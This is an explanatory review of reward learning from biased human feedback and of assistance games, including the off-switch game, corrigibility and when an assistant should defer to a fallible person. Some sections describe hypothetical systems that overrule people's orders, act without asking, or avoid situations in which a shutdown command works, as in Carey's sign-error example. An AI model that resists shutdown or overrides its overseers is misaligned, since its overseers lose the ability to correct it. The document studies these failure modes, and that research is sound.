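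### Fitting β to each annotator

The same idea applies to people who differ in care. Suppose either A is better by 1 or B is better by 1, with equal prior probability. A careful annotator (β = 2) picks A once, and a careless one (β = 0.5) picks B twice. If the algorithm assumes β = 1 for both, it gives A a 27% chance of being better, compared with 73% if it uses the correct values. A fitted β can therefore change the ranking when sources of different quality disagree.

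Developers rarely know the true rewards, so they have to estimate the annotators' reliability and the rewards together. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) shows that this joint estimation problem is generally not convex, so an ordinary search can settle on values that aren't the best available. Having annotators judge the same pairs makes it easier to estimate their relative reliability (β), provided they want the same things equally strongly.

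Some methods estimate more than one number per person. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates how often each annotator answers "A", "B" or "tie" given each possible true answer. The true answers are unknown, so the method alternates between inferring them from everyone's responses and updating these estimates. *PEBS* (2026) argues that pooling everyone's judgements produces a reward model that matches no individual. It estimates a scale and an offset for each person and pulls these towards the group's values, which is sensible when someone has given only a few judgements.

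Inferring annotators' reliability from how often they agree with each other works if they make different mistakes, but it strengthens any bias they share, as the robust losses do. If eight of ten annotators favour long answers, the two who judge the content will look unreliable and get less weight.

### Why a fitted β can't remove a bias

A positive β multiplies every difference in reward by the same amount, so it can change the size of an inferred difference but never its direction. Suppose again that an annotator unknowingly adds 1 to the reward of the longer answer. Researchers calibrate her β on pairs in which one answer is better by 0.5, and the better answer is longer in half of the pairs. She chooses correctly 82% of the time when the better answer is longer and 38% of the time when it is shorter, or 60% overall. The fitted β is about 0.8, so the algorithm models her as slightly careless.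 Because she rejects a better but shorter answer 62% of the time, the algorithm then infers that the longer one is better by 0.63.

Ghosal and colleagues' simulations show that fitting β can be useful even when the formula containing it is wrong. It helped when simulated people were short-sighted or focused on the most intense moment of an experience. It made no difference when they were over-optimistic or over-pessimistic, because the best β then varied too much between reward functions. For most biases, fitting β was still much less effective than using the correct model of the bias, which Chan and colleagues had already shown to be valuable.

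### A separate weight for every comparison

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, let β vary from one comparison to the next. An AI judge estimates the probability D that the answer the annotator chose reflects a cognitive bias, and the comparison then gets its own β:

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k · (θ − D)))

Here θ is the value of D at which a comparison's β falls to one half, and k sets how sharply it falls. In the main experiment, θ was 0.4 and k was 30, so β falls steeply, from 0.998 at D = 0.2 to 0.002 at D = 0.6.

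The weight depends on what the annotator chose. A label is especially useful when the annotator has avoided a well-known trap. When Horter and colleagues based β only on how likely the question was to mislead people, the benefit disappeared.

The main experiment used CogBias, a collection of about 29,000 questions designed to reveal 29 kinds of bias. Horter and colleagues reduced each question to a correct answer and a biased one. They created the labels themselves instead of collecting them from people. Each question had four labels, three preferring the biased answer and one preferring the correct one. They then trained a reward model on the labels and used it to train Mistral 7B, a small language model.

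The untrained model answered 42.4% of the test questions correctly. Training with β fixed at 1 lowered this to 1.8%, and training with a separate β for each comparison raised it to 67.6%.

A single question shows why no fixed β could have worked. If three labels favor the biased answer and one favors the correct answer, the biased answer leads by 1.1 at β = 1 and by 11 at β = 0.1. It scores higher in both cases, and reinforcement learning then trains the model to give it nearly every time. If the judge instead gives the three biased labels a D of 0.6 and the correct label a D of 0.2, the correct answer leads by about 5.6. But if the judge gets the two answers the wrong way round, the biased answer leads by 7.8, which is worse than using no judge.

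The judge for CogBias was another version of Mistral 7B. It compared each pair of answers in both orders and picked the more biased one. Horter and colleagues checked it on 20 labelled examples of each kind of bias and reversed its choices for any kind where it was usually wrong. After this correction, it identified the biased answer 82% of the time.

Results depended almost entirely on how accurate the judge was. For the 21 kinds of bias on which it was right more than 85% of the time, training with the weights improved accuracy by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. For the four on which it was right less than 55% of the time, the improvement was at most 1 point. Horter and colleagues find it reassuring that a poor judge did no harm, but the fixed-β model scored only about 2%, so accuracy had almost no room to fall. They also added noise to the judge's scores and found that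 the resulting weights still helped more than they hurt, but they didn't retrain any models on those weights.

Changing the mix of labels shows how much the judge contributed.

| Biased labels for each correct one | Fixed β = 1 | Separate β for each comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

In the first row, every question has one label for each answer, so the labels contain no information about which answer is right. The model still scored 82.7%, almost the same as the judge's own accuracy. A developer who trained on the judge's verdicts alone might have done just as well, and probably better where biased labels outnumbered the others three to one. The experiment shows that a good judge can compensate for a badly biased dataset by supplying knowledge the simulated annotators lacked. It doesn't show whether human feedback adds anything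 once such a judge is available.

Other tests gave smaller gains. A second language model, Qwen3 8B, improved from 45.8% to 60.0%. On a dataset of 205 questions with GPT-5.2 as the judge, the method scored 49.2% against 9–10% for a fixed β, but the test set had only 21 questions. A model trained on that dataset answered 44.3% of CogBias's anchoring questions correctly, up from 37.7% for the untrained model, although guessing between two options would give about 50%. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, barely changed.

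The method's main advantage is that it can address systematic bias, which a fixed β and the losses that correct for random flips can't. To use it on ordinary preference data, a developer would need a judge that detects biases such as a preference for long or agreeable answers and doesn't share them. Horter and colleagues could check and correct their judge against known correct answers, but most questions on which people ask an assistant for advice have no such answers.

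### What KTO takes from prospect theory

Kahneman–Tversky Optimisation puts a description of human bias into the training objective. Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed it in *KTO* (2024), drawing on prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people make risky choices. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) lists the theory's three main principles: people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, become less sensitive to changes further from that point, and are affected more by losses than by equal gains.

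KTO needs only a label of "good" or "bad" for each answer, with no comparisons. Let g be the logarithm of how much more likely training has made an answer, and let z be the average of g over the model's current answers, which serves as the reference point. Training then tries to maximise:

value of a good answer = w₁ · σ(s · (g − z))

value of a bad answer = w₂ · σ(s · (z − g))

The constant s sets how quickly sensitivity falls with distance from the reference point. A developer sets the degree of loss aversion by choosing w₁ and w₂, and can make bad answers count for more by raising w₂.

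In the paper's experiments, KTO matched or outperformed methods that learn from comparisons, despite using simpler labels. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that such objectives work partly because they reflect human biases in decision-making. Although the results are good evidence that the method works, they only weakly support this explanation, because the developer chooses the weights and the formula doesn't measure the annotators' loss aversion. A better test would estimate each annotator's loss aversion separately and check whether the weights that train the best model vary with it.

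Some of KTO's success also has a simpler explanation. The curve σ is steepest at the reference point and nearly flat far from it. With s = 1 and both weights at 1, a label's influence is 0.25 at the reference point and 0.05 when g is 3 away. A label that strongly contradicts the model therefore has little influence, as in Hölder-DPO. This would help with wrong labels, whatever their cause, but it would also slow learning from correct labels that strongly contradict the model. *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024), which adapts KTO to image generators, describes the original method as resilient to noise.

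Researchers also use KTO's formula when no person judges the answers. *Step-KTO* (2025) labels a mathematical solution good if its final answer matches the known one, and *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) takes its labels from running code. Any benefit in these cases can't come from matching an annotator's biases.

KTO also doesn't try to work out what people would have said without their biases, so it learns any bias that their labels share.

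### Who decides that a preference is a mistake

Giving a judgement less weight because it looks biased means deciding that the annotator was wrong about what she wants. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule explicit feedback risks paternalism. They respond that they do so only where long-established psychological experiments have found that people choose less rationally.

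This defence is convincing for some of their questions. In one famous problem, people read about a politically active woman named Linda and tend to say she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That can't be true, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, and most people would accept the correction once they saw why. The defence is weaker for loss aversion, since someone may simply care more about avoiding a harm than about gaining an equal benefit. Experts don't always agree on what is rational. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known problem about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

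Whether developers may overrule an annotator also depends on why they asked her. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, the philosopher Steve Coyne distinguishes three roles. Annotators can extend the developers' judgement to cases the developers have no time for. They can provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they can have the authority to decide because they represent the public. The table gives Coyne's examples and what each role implies for overruling annotators.

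| Role | Example | When developers may overrule her |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extension | Should the assistant sound excited or neutral? | Whenever they disagree |
| Evidence about facts | Is this medication dose correct? | When they have better evidence |
| Evidence about a community's views | Is it offensive to repeat a rude word from a song? | When she has misreported those views |
| Authority | Should the assistant say who won the 2020 US election? | Not just because they think she is wrong |

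Horter and colleagues' method fits questions of fact, where it makes sense to discount a label if a better-informed judge disagrees with it. Methods that infer reliability from agreement fit both questions of fact and extension. They don't suit the other two cases, in which Coyne argues that developers shouldn't expect annotators to agree. Someone from a minority group who finds a joke offensive when most annotators don't may be reporting her view perfectly, and giving her a low β would remove the information the developers wanted from her.

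Instructions often leave annotators' role unclear. Coyne points out that OpenAI told InstructGPT's annotators to check that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without making clear whose standard to apply. If some annotators follow company policy and others their own values, they will disagree however careful they are, and the fitted β will make them look careless. Coyne recommends separating the qualities that annotators judge and choosing the annotators' role for each. Developers could then decide separately for facts, tone and politics whether to correct for bias.

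A developer might also claim publicly that a representative group of people decided how its system behaves, even though an AI judge had given many of their choices almost no weight. Coyne warns that such claims can make developers seem less responsible for a system's behaviour than they are.

Developers could avoid some of these problems by sending a flagged comparison back to the annotator, explaining the suspected mistake, and keeping her second answer. This costs more than reweighting. It would work best for errors like the one about Linda, where the explanation is short and hard to dispute. On contested questions, the behavior of Slovic and Tversky's participants suggests that her second answer may depend on which argument she has just heard.

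## Assistants that decide when to defer to a fallible person

When someone tells an AI assistant to stop, the assistant has to work out whether she has spotted a problem or made a mistake. Researchers study this decision using assistance games, in which a person and an assistant act in the same environment and share a reward function that only the person knows. The assistant starts with a probability for each possible reward function and treats everything she does, including telling it to stop, as evidence about which one is correct.

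Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) argue in *AssistanceZero* that assistance games avoid two problems with RLHF. The assistant's score depends on the true reward, so it gains nothing by fooling the person into approving bad work. It is also uncertain about what the person wants, which gives it a reason to ask. But it still needs a model of human behavior to interpret what the person does, and a poor model could make it unhelpful to real people.

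### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents the simplest version of the problem. A system is considering an action but doesn't know its value, U, to a person who does. The system can act without asking, switch itself off (worth 0), or defer by proposing the action and letting her allow it or switch the system off.

A person who never errs allows the action only when U is positive. Deferring to her is therefore worth the average of U with every negative value replaced by zero, which can't be less than the value of acting or of switching off:

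incentive to defer = average of max(U, 0) − max(average of U, 0)

Suppose the action is worth +2 with probability 0.8 and −1 with probability 0.2. Acting is worth 1.4 on average (0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 1), and deferring to a perfect judge is worth 1.6. The incentive to defer is the difference, 0.2, which is the average harm the judge prevents. If the system already knew the action's value U, it would learn nothing from the judge's decision and the incentive would be zero.

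*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) points out that this result assumes asking does not lower the payoff. In the example, if interrupting her lowers it by more than 0.2, the system does better by acting without asking, even though she is never wrong.

### When the person can be wrong

Now suppose she makes the right decision with probability p, whether the action is good or bad:

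value of deferring = 0.8 · p · 2 − 0.2 · (1 − p) · 1 = 1.8p − 0.2

This is more than 1.4 only if p is above 1.6/1.8, or about 89%. The threshold is high because the action is four times as likely to be good as bad, and blocking a good action loses twice as much as allowing a bad one.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) lets the person's accuracy differ between good and bad actions. The system's best choice then depends on five numbers: the probability that the action is good, the average value of good actions, the average value of bad ones, and how often the person judges each kind correctly. In the example, a person who blocks every bad action must still allow at least 87.5% of good ones for deferring to be worthwhile. Deferring to someone who never blocks a good action is never worse than not asking. If the person approves everything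 because she trusts the system, deferring is worth 1.4, the same as not asking.

In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) object that Wängberg and colleagues represent an irrational person as someone trying to minimise her own utility. That is an odd description of human error, but it doesn't affect the threshold, because with two options the wrong choice is always the worse one.

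If the person is Boltzmann-rational instead, deferring to her in the example pays if β is above about 1.13, at which point she allows 91% of good actions and blocks 76% of bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived a general formula for a system whose uncertainty about U follows a normal distribution:

incentive to defer = variance of U · average slope − |mean of U| · P(she overrules the system's best guess)

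The slope is how much her probability of allowing the action rises for each extra unit of value. Deferring is therefore most attractive when the system is very unsure of the action's value and her decisions respond strongly to that value. With a mean of 1 and β = 1, deferring is worse than acting by about 0.1 if the standard deviation is 1, but better by about 0.6 if it is 3. Their example of the opposite extreme is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the right action is clear and the car shouldn't offer its passenger an off switch.

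A system that is certain of U never does better by deferring to someone who sometimes errs. Benavoli and colleagues showed how a system could become certain by accident. They simulated 1,000 people, each of whom gave 30 noisy preferences, and compared ways of learning U from those preferences. A method that kept only the single best estimate of U never deferred, even though 30 noisy preferences leave considerable uncertainty. An ordinary RLHF reward model also gives a single estimate, so a system that used one to decide whether to defer would have the same flaw.

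### Overrating and underrating the person

A system that misestimates p can place it on the wrong side of the 89% threshold. The table shows how much worse the outcome is in the example when this happens.

| Person is right | System assumes | System's choice | Average value | Loss compared with the better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 80% | Acts | 1.40 | 0.11 |
| 100% | 80% | Acts | 1.40 | 0.20 |
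| 80% | 95% | Defers | 1.24 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 95% | Defers | 0.70 | 0.70 |

In the first row, the system underrates her and overrides objections that are usually correct. She would have stopped a bad action 19% of the time and wrongly blocked a good one 4% of the time. In the last two rows, the system overrates her and loses value mainly because she blocks good actions.

On these numbers, overrating people looks like the worse mistake. Underrating them loses at most 0.2, because that is all the harm there is to prevent. The comparison changes if the system has also underestimated the harm. Suppose the bad outcome is really worth −50, but the system's estimate is −1. Acting is then worth −8.4 on average, while deferring to someone who is right 95% of the time is worth about 1. Even deferring to someone who decides by tossing a coin halves the average loss to 4.2. The case for erring towards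 deference therefore depends on how likely the system is to have underestimated the harm.

Designers could encourage deference by making the system less certain than its evidence justifies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this makes the system less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions the system has to choose from.

### Orders that can't change the system's choice

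Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, argues that an off switch matters most when the system's model is wrong, which is also when the argument for deferring breaks down. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is an earlier name for assistance games.)

In his example, a risky option is worth either 2 or −50 to the person, with equal probability, and a safe one is worth 1. One system in ten has a sign error in its code and calculates the risky option's two possible values as 2 and 54. Her orders can change which of these the faulty system considers more likely, but both are better than 1, so it takes the risky option whatever she says. The −50 outcome therefore happens 5% of the time, which lowers the average by 2.5. The other 95% of cases can add at most 1.9, so the average is negative however well she gives orders.

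A shutdown command that bypasses the system's reasoning raises the average to 0.9. The person orders the safe option and then a shutdown, so a working system earns 1 and a faulty one stops at 0. But the faulty system will avoid the situations in which the command works if it can, which makes the average negative again. Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on something simpler than a correct model of everything people might value, such as one small, verified piece of code. This seems right, though his last example shows that such code isn't enough by itself.

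### Obedience with the wrong human model

In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied a robot that receives a long series of orders from a person. The robot infers what the person wants from the orders so far, then decides whether to follow the latest one. If its model is correct and the person sometimes errs, the best such robot gets better results than one that always obeys. As it learns the person's preferences, it becomes less obedient, until it follows an order only when that order is the best option.

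They then gave the robot an incorrect β. If the robot simply picks the reward function that makes her orders most probable (the maximum-likelihood estimate), it behaves as it would with the correct β, because the error only rescales the inferred rewards. A robot that also uses prior probabilities can behave differently. Suppose it starts with an 80% probability that B is better than A by 1 and a 20% probability of the reverse, and she orders A. If it assumes β = 2, her order raises the probability that A is better from 20% to 65% and it obeys, but if it assumes β = 1, the probability rises only to 40% and it overrules her.

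Errors about what she might care about have more predictable effects. In simulations, a robot whose model left out some of the features she valued was less obedient than it should have been, and sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed. It could not explain orders based on the missing features, so it treated those orders as mistakes. A robot whose model included irrelevant features was more obedient than necessary but eventually did as well as possible.

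A maximum-likelihood robot should follow a person's first order as long as some reward function in its model could make that order the best choice. Milli and colleagues used this fact to design a check on the robot's model. Their robot obeys for a trial period and records how often it would have followed each order if that order had come first. If the rate is well below 100%, the model is probably missing something and the robot stays obedient. With a trial of ten orders, this robot did better than the ordinary version when features were missing and equally well when none were. Carey's sign error might still pass the check, and he warns that a system that guards against some errors in its model can still ignore people because of others.

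### What each side knows and means

A system should sometimes act without asking, even if the person is perfectly rational, because each has information the other lacks. In Garber and colleagues' example, an assistant has code for deleting files but doesn't know which version of the operating system the user has. The user knows the version but can't tell which one the code was written for.

| User's system | Older code | Newer code |
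| --- | --- | --- |
| Version 1 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2 | −1 | +5 |

All four cases are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0. If the assistant always asks, the user does best by refusing on version 1 and agreeing on version 2, which is worth 1 on average. If the assistant runs older code without asking and asks only about newer code, the average rises to 1.75. The user answers requests as before, and the whole gain comes from running older code on version 1, which the user would have refused. Garber and colleagues also found cases in which giving the person more information makes an optimal assistant defer less.

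An assistant can also misread a person by assuming that she acts as if she were alone. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example in which a person and a robot each add one block to a stack. One design needs both blocks at the sides, and the other needs one at the side and one on top. Suppose she wants the first design, which the robot considers 20% likely, and puts her block at the side. Someone building the second design alone would do the same half the time, so the robot's probability for the first rises only to 33%. The robot therefore puts its block on top and builds the wrong design, and no move of hers could have prevented this.

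Their solution is for the robot to treat her move as a deliberate signal. Someone who wanted the second design would have started at the top to make that clear, so the robot takes a block at the side to mean the first. If she does choose her moves as signals, the robot always builds the right design. If she instead places her block at random when she wants the second design, it builds the right one only 60% of the time, compared with 80% for the robot that assumed she was acting alone. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that treating moves as signals gives people more control even when the model is inaccurate. They tested the approach only in calculations, so how often people signal this clearly remains an open question.

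Assistance games are also hard to solve. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) give efficient algorithms for repeated games that achieve at least 63% of the reward of the best fixed pair of strategies in the long run. They also prove, under a standard complexity-theory assumption, that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share. The guarantee requires the person to follow a prescribed algorithm too, so we can infer little from it about ordinary users.

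### Assistants trained with learned human models

Laidlaw and colleagues used recordings of real people to build a human model for a much larger assistance game. In the video game Minecraft, a person builds a house from a plan that the assistant can't see, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans. Five people played 18 recorded sessions, half of them with an experienced player helping.

The researchers compared models that only maximise reward, models that imitate the recordings, and models that combine imitation with planning. For models that used recordings, the table shows the versions trained on the full set.

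| Human model | Error in predicting people's actions | Share of house built alone in 10 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward only, roughly Boltzmann-rational | 12.2 | 99% |
| Reward only, with planning | 6.9 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.9 | 41% |
| Imitation with planning | 2.0 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The reward-only models built far more efficiently than people do. Imitation predicted individual actions best, but its small errors accumulated and it built too slowly. The combined model came closest to human behavior overall, so Laidlaw and colleagues used it to train their assistant.

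Sixteen people then built the same house alone and with each of three helpers, in random order. They rated the new assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for one trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with the new assistant than when working alone. Several were impressed by how the assistant handled corrections. After someone removed one or two misplaced blocks, it removed others like them.

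This is good evidence that assistance games can work outside toy problems. It is weaker evidence that they work with fallible people, because participants had the plan in front of them and could hardly be wrong about the goal. The study also didn't compare the assistant with one trained by full RLHF. Participants tried only the assistant trained with the combined human model, so the study can't show how much that model contributed.

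A later experiment with chat assistants varied only the human model. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of a small language model in conversations with different simulated users. The setup has the basic structure of an assistance game, though they don't call it one. The simulated user has a goal that the assistant can't see, and AI judges score the conversation with that goal in view. One simulator was a language model prompted to play a user, and another was the same model fine-tuned on messages from real users.

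In Suh and colleagues' test with 283 people, the assistant trained with the role-playing simulator beat the untrained one 51% of the time, which is no better than chance. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator beat the untrained one 58% of the time and the role-play-trained one 57% of the time. Laidlaw and colleagues had suggested extending their method to chat by prompting a language model, possibly one fine-tuned on real conversations, to act as the user. These results suggest that the fine-tuning matters.

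The gains are modest and based on which assistant people preferred, so they could partly reflect a more agreeable style. On a separate benchmark with AI judges, the advantage was largest for creative writing and not statistically significant for maths or coding, where understanding the user probably matters less. Using a larger model to play the user didn't help, but using a larger fine-tuned simulator did.

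Suh and colleagues also tested each assistant with simulators not used in its training. The assistants trained with role-played users did much worse with the fine-tuned simulator, while the assistant trained with that simulator did well with role-played users. Developers could use this kind of test as an easy check for an unrealistic human model before testing an assistant on people.
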